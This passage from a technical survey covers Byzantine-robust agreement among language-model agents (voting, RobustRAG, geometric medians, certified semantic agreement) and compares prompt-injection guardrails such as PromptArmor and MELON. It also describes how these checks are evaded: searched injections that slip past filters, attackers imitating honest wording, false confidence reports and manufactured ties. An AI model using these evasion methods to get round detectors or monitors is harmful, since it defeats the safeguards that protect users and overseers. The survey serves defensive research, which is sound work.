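These tests included no attacker, and AgentAuditor would probably be easier to attack than a vote. One hostile agent among five can't outvote four that agree, but under AgentAuditor it can win by writing a branch that the auditor selects. The auditor is a language-model judge and has the same weaknesses as other such judges. The embedding step adds another weakness, because a step and its negation often have almost the same vector. The software could therefore merge them, and the disagreement would never reach the auditor.

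### What isolation can guarantee

Majority voting puts a provable limit on what an attacker can do, which no judge in these studies offers. Suppose that the members vote without seeing each other's work and that an attacker can corrupt at most c votes. Each corrupted vote reduces the lead by at most two, by moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. An answer that leads by more than 2c votes before the attack therefore still wins. Likewise, if an answer leads by more than 2c in a count that may already include corrupted votes, it would have won without the attack.

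One corrupted vote cannot change the result when nine votes split six to three, because it can at most narrow the split to five to four. It can reverse a result that was already five to four. The proof holds even for an attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system. It relies on a trusted program to count the votes, so the stricter limits on Byzantine agreement between machines that do not trust one another do not apply.

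*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to answering questions from retrieved documents. A model normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so one malicious passage can determine the whole answer. The paper's system, RobustRAG, has the model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages, so a malicious passage can spoil only one answer.

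The answers are free text, so the software can't just count identical ones. It extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards those below a threshold. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. With three passages, one of them malicious, and a threshold of two, a keyword that appears in both honest answers always survives. The attacker cannot introduce a new keyword, because it would appear in only one answer. The attacker can decide only whether to keep keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer.

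This leaves a finite number of possible keyword lists. To certify a question, the software runs the final step on every list that an attacker could produce and records the worst answer. If an attacker could manipulate more than about 15 keywords, there are too many combinations to try, so the software treats the question as having no guarantee.

Xiang and colleagues concentrated on the case of one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the ordinary method. Its certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that for 38% of questions, no malicious passage can prevent a correct answer. It also answered roughly another 33% correctly without an attack, but the proof does not guarantee those answers under one. In tests, the success rate of known attacks fell from over 90% to about 10%. Those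 tests were static, so they do not measure how often adaptive attacks would succeed, but the certified accuracy holds against adaptive attacks too.

The drawback of this guarantee is that a model reading one passage at a time can't combine facts from several. Reading passages in larger groups helps but leaves fewer votes. For example, ten passages read in pairs give five answers, and a single malicious passage spoils one of them. Xiang and colleagues also point out that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones. This condition fails if an attacker can place many pages high in the search results or if few pages cover the subject.

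In a consensus check on a model's output, c is the limit on the number of corrupted votes, and one poisoned page that every member reads can corrupt them all. If five copies of one model each read a different page, one poisoned page corrupts only one vote. Separating the sources therefore limits how many votes one page can corrupt, a guarantee that using different models does not provide. An agent that has to act on a single email can't use this defense because it has only one source.

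## Geometric medians and certified agreement over texts

A vote works when software can sort the members' answers into a few groups and count them, but scores and embeddings have to be combined into one result instead. Medians resist dishonest members better than averages do, and research on distributed computing has established how many dishonest members a median can tolerate. These guarantees apply well to judges' scores and much less well to embeddings of free text.

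### Averages that resist dishonest members

Suppose five judges score an answer from 0 to 10. Three honest judges give 7, 8 and 8, and two attackers give 0. The mean is 4.6, but the median, the middle score, is 7. The median stays between 7 and 8 whatever scores the attackers give, because the honest judges are a majority. If three of the five judges were attackers, they could set the median to any score.

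A trimmed mean drops the same number of scores from the top and the bottom and averages the rest. Dropping one score from each end leaves 0, 7 and 8, with a mean of 5. The rule therefore resists only as many colluding attackers as the number of scores it drops from each end.

A median limits the attackers' influence but does not remove it. If the honest scores were 3, 7 and 9, two attackers could set the median to 3 or 9. Attackers can move the median further when the honest judges disagree more.

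The geometric median extends the idea to vectors. For vectors x₁ to xₙ, it is the point z that minimises the total distance to all of them,

z = argmin Σ ‖z − xᵢ‖.

In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In higher dimensions, each vector pulls z towards itself with the same strength, however far away it is. With the mean, the pull grows with distance, so extreme vectors have more influence.

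Suppose that f of the n vectors come from attackers and that every honest vector lies within a distance r of some point c. Let D be the distance from c to the geometric median. Moving from c to the median increases the distance to each honest vector by at least D − 2r and reduces the distance to each attacker's vector by at most D. Since the median minimises the total distance, this move cannot increase the total, so (n − f)(D − 2r) − fD ≤ 0. If f is less than half of n, it follows that

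D ≤ 2r(n − f) / (n − 2f).

With one attacker among five members, the median lies within 2.7r of c. With two, the bound is 6r, and with seven among 15 it is 16r. The guarantee holds for any minority of attackers, but it weakens as they approach half of the members, and it depends on the honest spread r.

Researchers developed these methods for distributed training, in which many machines each compute an update to a model and a server combines the updates. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, proved that training with the geometric median still converges if fewer than half of the machines are Byzantine and the honest updates do not vary too much. When 6 of 20 machines sent random noise, averaging failed, while the geometric median performed as if there had been no attack.

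Krum, an earlier method that Xie and colleagues used for comparison, selects one of the submitted vectors instead of computing a new one. For each vector, it sums the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the vector with the lowest sum. Its guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so it needs at least seven members to resist two attackers. Five are too few because Krum would then use only one neighbour for each vector. With the scores 7, 8, 8, 0 and 0, for example, the two zeros would each have a sum of zero and tie with the two eights.

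### Why agreement between machines needs 3f + 1 members

An honest majority is enough for a median if a trusted program collects the values. If the members run on separate machines and must agree among themselves, an attacker can also send different messages to different machines. If there is also no limit on how late a message may arrive, a machine can't wait for more than n − f replies, because f members may never answer.

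Two honest machines may therefore act on different sets of n − f replies. These sets share at least n − 2f members, up to f of which may have sent the two machines different replies. The sets are certain to share an honest member only if n − 2f is at least f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1. For example, if one of four members is an attacker, any two sets of three share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest, whereas with only three members, two sets of two may share only the attacker.

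The members can record their agreement in a certificate, a set of at least 2f + 1 signatures on the same message. At most f of the signers are Byzantine, so at least f + 1 are honest. The signatures must cover identical bytes, because the members sign a cryptographic hash of the message, called its digest. Two honest agents who write "the trial found no benefit" and "no benefit appeared in the trial" therefore produce unrelated digests.

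The members can instead sign something they all compute from the same set of texts, such as a verdict or a rounded average of the embeddings. Rounded averages can still differ between machines, because two almost equal numbers can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, encoding the same texts in a second software environment changed individual components of the 768-component vectors by up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. If the average difference were only 10⁻⁸, two machines that rounded to six decimals would get the same digest about once in 2,000 attempts. Rounding to two decimals would raise the chance of a match to about 97%, but it could move the vector by a fifth of the distance that the protocol allows between agreeing texts.

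### What a median protects

A median of judges' scores and a median of answers' embeddings protect against different attackers. Because the judges all rate the same answer, honest scores should lie fairly close together, and the median limits the effect of judges who lie. The median doesn't help when the answer itself misleads the honest judges.

With embeddings, the attacker writes one of the answers. The median keeps an extreme answer from moving the centre, but its benefit over a mean is smaller than in distributed training because embeddings usually have length 1, so one attacker among n members can shift the mean by at most 2/n. A harmful answer whose embedding lies close to the honest ones is a more serious problem, because the attack can succeed without moving the centre. The median of several embeddings is not the embedding of any text, so the software still has to choose an answer.

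### DecentLLMs

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* presents DecentLLMs, in which worker models answer a question separately and evaluator models score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' five-part scores for each answer, then selects the answer with the highest total. It assumes signed messages and a known limit on delays, so it needs only an honest majority instead of 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones.

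On 100 multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs was right 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a simple majority vote. However, the researchers did not run the votes. They assumed the worst case, in which the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass. The evaluators' agreement step took about 221 seconds regardless of how many members were Byzantine, while leader-based agreement took longer with each consecutive Byzantine leader.

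The experiment mentioned earlier, in which the system chose a Byzantine agent's answer, used a single question. Eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of Byzantine ones, which gave full marks to a Byzantine worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system chose correctly with up to six Byzantine evaluators and failed with seven, although the honest evaluators were still in the majority.

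Splitting the score into five criteria may explain this failure. Each vector pulls the geometric median towards itself with a strength of one, so seven attackers who submit the same vector pull with a strength of seven. The eight honest vectors pull in slightly different directions, so their pulls partly cancel, and if their combined strength is seven or less, the median lands exactly on the attackers' vector. On a single scale, the eight honest pulls would all point the same way, add up to eight and outweigh the attackers' seven. The published totals suggest that an ordinary median would have kept the best honest answer ahead by 66 to 39 even with seven attackers.

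The Byzantine worker was also easy to catch, because its answer contained advertisements and altered numbers, and the honest evaluators gave it between 0 and 39 out of 100. An attacker could instead support a plausible mistake. One honest worker's answer was wrong but received a robust score of 83.0, against 88.2 for the winner. With the evaluators this uncertain, one dishonest evaluator among nine may be enough to make a wrong answer win. Using ordinary medians of the published totals, a Byzantine evaluator that gave this answer 100 and all the others zero would have put it first, by 85 to 84.

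### Proof of Quality

In a scheme called Proof of Quality, some networks of independently owned machines pay for a model's output according to scores from a sample of evaluators. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining these scores. Its five evaluators are small models that measure how similar an output is to a reference answer, so they are closer to embedding checks than to language-model judges. Five open models produced the outputs from 400 questions and articles.

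Medians helped even without an attacker. The mean of the five scores had a correlation of 0.581 with a measure of word overlap between output and reference, compared with 0.748 for the median and 0.725 for the trimmed mean. One evaluator had a correlation of −0.487, so it tended to give worse outputs higher scores, and a median limits the damage from such an evaluator. The best single evaluator reached 0.754, but using the median did not require knowing which one it was.

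The published table of attacks shows how much the average payment for an output changes when 80% of the evaluators are malicious. Ideally, the change would be zero.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Scores always lowered | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% |
| Scores always raised | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% |

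The median did worse than the mean against attackers who all pushed in the same direction, as the theory predicts for a malicious majority. Four of the five evaluators were malicious and each panel had three members, so every panel had at least two malicious members, who controlled the middle score. The mean still gave some weight to the honest evaluator's score when the honest evaluator was on the panel. The median and the trimmed mean have identical results because a trimmed mean of three scores keeps only the middle one.

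Tian and colleagues also tested a mean that gives more weight to evaluators whose scores are close to the consensus, but it performed almost exactly like the plain mean. The rule raised an evaluator's weight whenever its deviation was below half the scale, and typical deviations were 9% to 21%, so nearly every evaluator's weight could rise to the maximum.

Panel size matters because a random sample can have a malicious majority even when the whole pool does not. With two malicious evaluators in a pool of five, they form the majority in three of the ten possible panels of three. In a large pool that is 20% malicious, a panel of three has a malicious majority about 10% of the time and a panel of nine about 2%. Tian and colleagues varied the panel from one to five members and found that the average payment for an output stayed between 0.534 and 0.540. The evaluators' average reward fell from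 0.935 to 0.808, since larger panels disagree more. These figures measure payments, so they do not show how much a larger panel improves resistance to attack.

### A claim to tolerate six faulty agents in seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* that the CP-WBFT method reaches the right answer when six of seven agents are Byzantine, a fault rate of 85.7%. Each agent's answer has a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software either prompts the model for this score or estimates it with a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Agents first adopt the answer of any neighbour with a higher confidence score. The system then selects the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

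In a published example, six agents give the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.005 each, one gives the right answer with a confidence of 0.656, and the system chooses the single agent's answer. With the activation classifier, the system was right in every round in mathematics and in a test of safety judgements.

The Byzantine agents in these experiments were weaker models. With the activation classifier, the honest agent ran LLaMA3.1-8B and the six others ran the older LLaMA3-8B. When the software instead asked the models for their confidence, the honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the others ran GPT-3.5-turbo. For each task, Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions on which strong models did well and weak ones failed. The experiments therefore show that confidence can identify a competent model among less competent ones answering in good faith. Even this was unreliable when the models reported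 their own confidence, with the system right in only 20% to 40% of rounds on the safety test.

A worst-case adversary would lie about its confidence. If six honest agents agree on the right answer with a confidence of 0.9 and one attacker gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0, the wrong answer wins because its average confidence is higher. CP-WBFT therefore tolerates no Byzantine members when agents can report any confidence, which is worse than a majority vote.

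The classifier version would prevent false reports if the operator ran all the models and read their activations directly. But the members would then not be Byzantine in the usual sense, although a poisoned document could still mislead them. In the earlier test on Qwen3-4B, an optimised suffix roughly halved an activation classifier's detection rate, which suggests that such attacks are worth testing here too.

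### A protocol that certifies meaning

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* asks whether a group can certify agreement on its reasoning as well as on its verdict. The researchers ran ten agents, two of them Byzantine, on 50 claims about climate. The agents all used GPT-4o-mini and chose between support, refute and insufficient evidence. A round proceeds as follows:

1. A broadcast protocol ensures that all honest machines receive the same proposals.
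2. The software groups the proposals by verdict and takes the largest group, which must have at least 2f + 1 members, here five.
3. Within this group, it looks for at least five proposals whose embeddings lie close together. The limit is an angle of 0.65 radians, or 37 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of 0.80. These proposals form the core.
4. If there is such a core, the software computes the geometric median of its embeddings, rounds it, and hashes it together with the verdict. If there is none, the software certifies only the verdict, provided that it leads by at least one vote. Otherwise it stops without a result.
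5. At least five members sign the digest.

The main theoretical result, the containment lemma, shows that the embedding step cannot increase the number of rounds that the group can safely accept. Suppose that the core has more than (n + f)/2 members. They all gave the same verdict, so that verdict has more than (n + f)/2 votes. All the other verdicts together have fewer than n − (n + f)/2 = (n − f)/2. The verdict's lead is therefore greater than

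(n + f)/2 − (n − f)/2 = f.

If the verdict leads by more than f votes, it also leads among the honest agents, because the attackers cast at most f of its votes. Whenever the core is large enough to guarantee the verdict, a plain vote count already guarantees it. With ten agents and two attackers, the core needs seven members, while a plain count needs only a lead of three.

When the researchers set both methods to give this guarantee, the methods accepted the same tasks. They accepted 72% of tasks when the attackers wrote without seeing the honest proposals and 64% when the attackers could read the proposals first. The lemma implies that a larger experiment would find no difference either.

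The closeness of the embeddings in the core was also a poor predictor of whether the verdict matched the honest agents' leading verdict. Its AUROC was between 0.33 and 0.42, worse than chance. The verdict's lead was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.73 or 0.63, depending on whether the attackers could read the honest proposals.

### The tie-break flaw

The lemma compares the two methods at their strictest settings. The original protocol used looser settings, and in one of the 50 rounds it accepted a verdict that most honest agents had not given. Five honest agents answered "insufficient" and three answered "support". Both attackers also answered "support", which tied the vote at five each. The protocol's published tie-breaking rule favours "support", so it selected that group. All five members' embeddings were close enough, and the group had the five signatures it needed for a valid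 certificate.

This happened because the protocol, through an oversight, required a lead of at least one vote when it certified only a verdict but not when it also certified the embeddings. Two attackers could therefore succeed by creating a tie, although they would have needed a third to win outright.

The researchers fixed this with a four-line change that requires a lead of one vote in both cases, which eliminated the wrong acceptance. The acceptance rate fell from 90% to 88% when attackers could not see the honest proposals, and stayed at 92% when they could.

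The fix blocks this attack route but gives no general guarantee, because a lead of one is not greater than f = 2. For example, if four honest agents answer "insufficient", three "support" and one "refute", two attackers who answer "support" produce a lead of five to four, which passes the new rule. Only requiring a lead of three would exclude such cases, and that would lower the acceptance rate to 72% or 64%.

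### Four ways to decide whether proposals agree

An embedding step could still be useful if it kept bad reasoning out of the certified core. The researchers' first attacks could not test this because they aimed for a different verdict from the honest agents', which usually put the attackers in a different group. The researchers then wrote a second set in which the attacker gives the same verdict as the honest agents, cites real evidence and corrupts only the reasoning. In scope shift, the attacker quietly changes a time span, a quantity or the strength of a causal claim. In reasoning substitution, it replaces the argument with one that the evidence does not support. In half of the attacks, the researchers also told the attacker to imitate the honest agents' vocabulary, sentence structure, length and confidence.

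In a pilot on ten tasks, 70% to 100% of these attacks entered the core, depending on their type, and every certified result included at least one. Some entered because the code is looser than the specification. The specification requires a central proposal within 0.65 radians of every other member, but the code accepts any chain of proposals in which each is close to the next, so an honest proposal can link an attack to the group. Requiring a true centre would exclude some of the substituted reasoning, but 60% to 90% of the scope shifts were within 0.65 radians of the honest centre.

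The researchers then compared several ways of measuring how suspicious a proposal is.

- **Embedding geometry** measures the angle between the proposal's embedding and the geometric median of the honest embeddings. The encoder had special training to resist Byzantine texts.
- **Lexical conformity** collects the words that appear in more than half of the other proposals. The score is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity between this set and the proposal's own words, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either.
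- **Evidence overlap** does the same with the identifiers of the cited evidence.
- **A language-model judge**, GPT-4o, reads the claim, the evidence, the verdict and the reasoning, and rates from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supports the reasoning. It does not know which agents are honest.

Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, followed by the share of attacks detected at a 5% false positive rate.

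| Measure | Scope shift | Scope shift, imitating | Substituted reasoning | Substituted reasoning, imitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding geometry | 0.631 / 0% | 0.621 / 2% | 0.744 / 6% | 0.724 / 8% |
| Lexical conformity | 0.900 / 38% | 0.865 / 40% | 0.982 / 80% | 0.963 / 68% |
| Evidence overlap | 0.565 / 0% | 0.569 / 0% | 0.614 / 0% | 0.552 / 0% |
| Language-model judge | 0.807 / 30% | 0.775 / 10% | 0.877 / 40% | 0.859 / 50% |

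A simple comparison of sets of words had an AUROC of 0.865 to 0.982, compared with 0.621 to 0.744 for a trained encoder. It also involves no rounding, so all honest machines would compute the same result. Evidence overlap performed close to chance because the attackers cited the same real evidence as everyone else.

The judge ranked second, but its results are much less certain. They come from 10 tasks, with 40 attacks and 40 honest proposals, while the other three rows cover 50 tasks, 200 attacks and 400 honest proposals. Each of the judge's cells contains ten attacks, so one attack changes the detection rate by ten percentage points. The judge also has a harder job because it reads one proposal at a time, whereas word overlap compares each proposal with all the others.

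The attacks varied in how harmful they were. The same GPT-4o judge rated how well the evidence supported each text, and it gave 32% of the attacks 4 out of 10 or lower, but only 2% of the honest proposals. It also gave 20% of the attacks at least 8, so some of the attacks that the detectors missed may have been nearly harmless. No people checked these ratings. The judge was also one of the detectors being compared, which makes its detection results harder to interpret.

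### Honest dispersion and the 0.65 radius

The encoder did badly because the honest proposals were already far apart. In the ten-task pilot, the median angle between an honest proposal and the honest centre was 0.528 radians, and the 90th percentile was 0.992. For the four types of attack, the median angles ranged from 0.58 to 0.85.

Given these figures, no threshold works well. A radius of 0.65 radians rejects more than a tenth of the honest proposals and still accepts many attacks. Keeping 90% of the honest proposals would require a radius of 0.992 radians, a cosine similarity of only 0.55. This radius exceeds the median angle of every type of attack, so it would accept more than half of each. In the larger sample of 50 tasks, the 90th percentile for honest proposals was 0.94 radians, which leads to the same conclusion.

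*A Little Is Enough*, a 2019 paper by Baruch and colleagues on distributed training, described the same weakness. It showed that a few colluding machines could defeat distance-based defences by keeping their changes within the normal variation of the honest updates. Together, these small changes push the model in the direction the attackers want. The near-benign attacks on groups of agents also rely on honest members differing from one another. A geometric median does not solve this problem, because it only guarantees that the result stays within a multiple of the honest spread.

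### A tighter output format

If dispersion among honest agents' texts is the problem, an operator can reduce it by restricting what agents may write. The researchers tested this on eight tasks with three formats: a free explanation of up to 120 words, a form with fixed fields and no prose, and a short answer of at most six words. Angles are in radians.

| Format | Honest median | Honest 90th percentile | Attack median | Encoder, AUROC / detected | Words, AUROC / detected |
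|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.917 / 38% | 0.963 / 81% |
| Fixed fields | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 | 0.906 / 50% | 0.953 / 75% |
| Short answer | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 | 0.942 / 50% | 0.922 / 50% |

With short answers, the typical honest angle was about twenty times smaller than with free text, while the typical attack angle barely changed. The median attack was then well outside the range containing 90% of the honest answers, so a threshold could be set between them.

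The encoder's detection rate at 5% false positives rose only from 38% to 50%, less than the change in angles suggests. The 5% limit depends on the most unusual honest answers, which remained fairly far from the centre. The attacks were also cruder than those in the main comparison, and there were only 16 per format. Once honest answers are nearly identical, a program can compare the strings directly, so an encoder adds little.

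A six-word answer has no room for an explanation, so it cannot contain corrupted reasoning. But readers also cannot check how the agent reached it, a drawback of tighter formats that these figures do not measure. Restricting the format suits tasks such as looking up a value better than tasks whose purpose is to produce an explanation.

### Can any filter work on free text?

The paper concludes that no filter can work on free text when honest agents are this dispersed, whether it uses embeddings, logical entailment or a judge. This is too broad, because the paper's own word comparison detected 80% of one type of attack on free text at a 5% false positive rate. Dispersion depends on the measure, and two honest texts can be far apart in an encoder's space but still share most of their important words. The results show that this encoder's distances cannot separate honest texts from attacks well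 and that the judge's scores also overlap, but they do not rule out every other measure.

They don't show that word overlap is a secure filter either. An attacker could use the same words as the honest agents but change how the words relate. "The drought caused the fire" and "the fire caused the drought" contain the same words, so they get the same score. The researchers name this as the attack most likely to defeat their best measure, but they did not test it. Their imitating attackers were told to copy the honest style but got no feedback from the filter. The imitation lowered the AUROC by only 0.035 for scope shift and 0.019 for substituted reasoning.

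Word overlap may also have detected differences in style more than corrupted reasoning. An attacker can shift the scope of a claim by changing only a few words, which should hardly affect the overlap if the rest of the text resembles the honest texts. The high AUROC suggests that the attackers' texts differed from the honest ones in many other words too.

A further experiment in the same paper supports this reading. In it, an auditor must tell faithful restatements of the group's reasoning from corrupted ones, using only a compact record of that reasoning. One model wrote all the restatements, and many of the faithful ones deliberately used different words from the original. The embedding record did better, with an AUROC of 0.741 compared with 0.642 for the best word-based record. At 5% false positives, the embedding record detected only 21% of the corrupted statements and the word-based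 record 19%. An ordinary hash, which can't measure similarity, had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The advantage of comparing words may therefore depend on honest agents using similar vocabulary.

### Proof of origin and evidence of correctness

Certificates and cryptographic proofs can seem to provide more assurance than they do. A certificate from the protocol shows that at least f + 1 honest members computed the same result from the same proposals. It does not show that the result is true. In the tie-break case, for example, every signature was valid.

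VeriLLM, a 2025 protocol for networks of independently owned machines, instead checks whether a machine ran the model its owner says it ran. Other machines repeat the computation, using much less computing power, and compare the results. This matters when a customer pays for a large model, because the machine's owner could save money by running a smaller one. The check could also make it harder for a Byzantine member to invent the token probabilities or confidence scores that other defences depend on.

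A proof of origin does not show whether the text is right. If the genuine model reads a poisoned page and proposes to send out a password, honestly rerunning it on the same input will confirm that it produced that proposal. A correct answer from an unauthorised model would fail the check. An operator therefore still needs a separate verifier to decide whether to act on the output.

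## Guardrail models and re-execution tested on the same prompt injections

The verifiers described so far are hard to rank because researchers tested them on different tasks and against different attackers. The main exception is prompt injection, where several research groups have tested small classifiers, prompted language models and a check based partly on embeddings against the same injections. The first tests used fixed attacks, and later ones used attackers who search for injections that get past the verifier. In all of these tests, an agent reads text from outsiders, some of it written by the attacker. Most of the verifiers are guardrail models that read this text before the agent acts on it. The embedding-based check, MELON, examines the agent's proposed tool calls instead.

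### Small classifiers

Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard work in much the same way. Each starts from an encoder of the BERT family, which is much smaller than current language models (one version of PromptGuard has 86 million parameters). The developers train it further on harmless prompts, known injections and known jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its rules. Whenever a tool returns text, the classifier estimates the probability that the text contains an attack, and the software blocks or deletes it if the probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. This is close to an embedding check with a trained classifier on top, except that the training also adjusts the encoder.

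The classifier reads the returned text but not the user's request. It can learn what injections tend to look like, but it can't determine whether an instruction belongs in this particular text. This matters because to-do lists, meeting notes and software manuals contain many harmless instructions.

### A prompted model that removes injections

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, used an ordinary language model as the guardrail, without training it. Their system, also called PromptArmor, works as follows:

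1. A prompt asks the guardrail model whether the text contains an injected instruction.
2. If so, the guardrail model copies out the injected part.
3. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software searches the text for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them, and deletes the match.
4. The agent continues with whatever is left.

Deleting the injection lets the agent finish the user's task. If an injection stopped the run instead, an attacker could use one to sabotage the task. But any harmful text that the guardrail model fails to copy out for deletion still reaches the agent.

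The method works only if the model can recognize a prompt injection. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injected texts. When Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions, it missed 16%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did equally well with or without the definition.

### A detector that is easy to hijack

DataSentinel, another detector from 2025, checks a text by placing it after an instruction that tells a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. The text passes if the model repeats the key. Otherwise, something in the text has presumably diverted the model, and DataSentinel rejects the text.

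The developers trained this detector to be unusually easy to hijack, while still passing harmless text, so that an injection able to hijack the main model should hijack the detector too. An attacker must therefore hijack the main model without hijacking the detector. This is possible because the two models have different tasks. For example, a text can change how the main model classifies an email without affecting whether the detector repeats a key.

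### Running the agent again without the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, started from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on what the user asked for. MELON therefore runs the agent twice at every step:

1. In the normal run, the agent has the user's task and the tool outputs so far, and proposes its next tool calls.
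2. In the masked run, the same model receives the same tool outputs, but a neutral request, such as one for a summary, replaces the user's task.
3. The software saves any tool calls from the masked run for the rest of the task, because the masked run may follow an injection several steps before the normal run does.
4. The software describes each call in words, embeds the description, and compares every newly proposed call with every saved one. It stops the agent if any cosine similarity exceeds 0.8.

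Suppose a user asks for the opening hours on a web page that also contains an instruction to email a stranger. If the normal run generates a call to send the email, the masked run probably will too, which raises an alarm. If the user had asked for the email, only the normal run would generate the call, and it would go through.

MELON hardly depends on embeddings, which usually separate similar texts badly. When Zhu and colleagues varied the similarity threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, the attack success rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.11%. The check only has to match two versions of nearly the same tool call, and for emails it compares the recipient but not the body. When the researchers compared the model's whole replies instead of just its tool calls, 17.3% of attacks succeeded. MELON therefore uses embeddings only in its last step. Its main evidence comes from a second run of a language model,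 which roughly doubles the cost of model calls.

MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine were real risks, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. An operator whose users often make such requests would still count these alarms as false positives.

The paper's full title calls the defence "provable". The proof covers an extended version with n masked runs, each with a different neutral request. The software averages their similarity scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If μ is the expected score under attack, the chance of missing the attack is at most

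exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With 100 runs, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. It holds only if the runs err independently and μ exceeds θ, and an attacker can undermine both conditions. All the runs use the same model and read the same injected text, so a text that misleads one may mislead most of them. If the attacker finds a text that the masked runs ignore, μ falls below θ, and extra runs make a miss more likely.

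### Results against fixed attacks

Shi and colleagues compared these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, including a bank and an office. Combining the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 cases. The agent and PromptArmor both used GPT-4.1. The researchers tried four fixed attack templates in each case and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

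| Defence | Harmless texts flagged | Injected texts missed | Attacks succeeding | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| Protect AI | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |
| MELON | not reported | not reported | 3.2% | 58.6% |
| PromptArmor | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |

PromptArmor looks nearly perfect here, and Protect AI's small classifier looks unusable. The classifier flagged 28% of harmless texts, and an agent reads several texts per task, each of which can trigger a false alarm. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the classifier interrupted 62% of harmless tasks, about the rate expected from three independent checks per task, each with a 28% chance of a false alarm.

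Shi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, using a program that repeatedly rewrote attack templates and kept those that worked. Only 0.34% of the resulting attacks succeeded against PromptArmor. However, the templates were also poor attacks without a defence, succeeding 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates that the same program developed against the undefended agent. The program apparently found little that worked against PromptArmor and so had little to improve on. The low success rate is therefore only weak evidence that PromptArmor would withstand a better search.

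### Attackers who search

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already shown in March 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, how much searching for stronger attacks could change such results. With full access to the weights of small open models, they used gradients to find text that would both hijack the agent and pass the detector. Protect AI's classifier detected 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the optimised attacks on one agent and 10% of those on another. For the first agent, the detection rate of a language model prompted to spot attacks fell from 34% to zero. All eight defences in the study failed more than half the time, although each test used only 100 cases and the agents ran on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

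In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues extended this to larger models and twelve defences. Three of the defences changed the prompt, three retrained the main model, four were separate filters, and two (DataSentinel and MELON) relied on something the attacker was not supposed to know. The researchers chose among four kinds of attack for each defence:

- Gradient search uses the model's weights to choose replacement words.
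- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising attempts and has a language model rewrite them.
- Human attackers write and revise attempts by hand.

The attack used evolutionary search against the filters and MELON, with up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The attacking model received its earlier attempts, the agent's responses and a second model's rating of its progress. For the filters, it also received the detector's decision and confidence score.

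The table shows results for two main models. The static attack is a single fixed template from AgentDojo, and the number of attempts is the median across the scenarios where the search succeeded. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attempts needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
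|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 38 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 72 without a defence. Some of its resistance may come from rejecting more text, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would be as robust at a threshold with an acceptable number of false positives. PromptGuard hardly interfered with harmless tasks but stopped few attacks.

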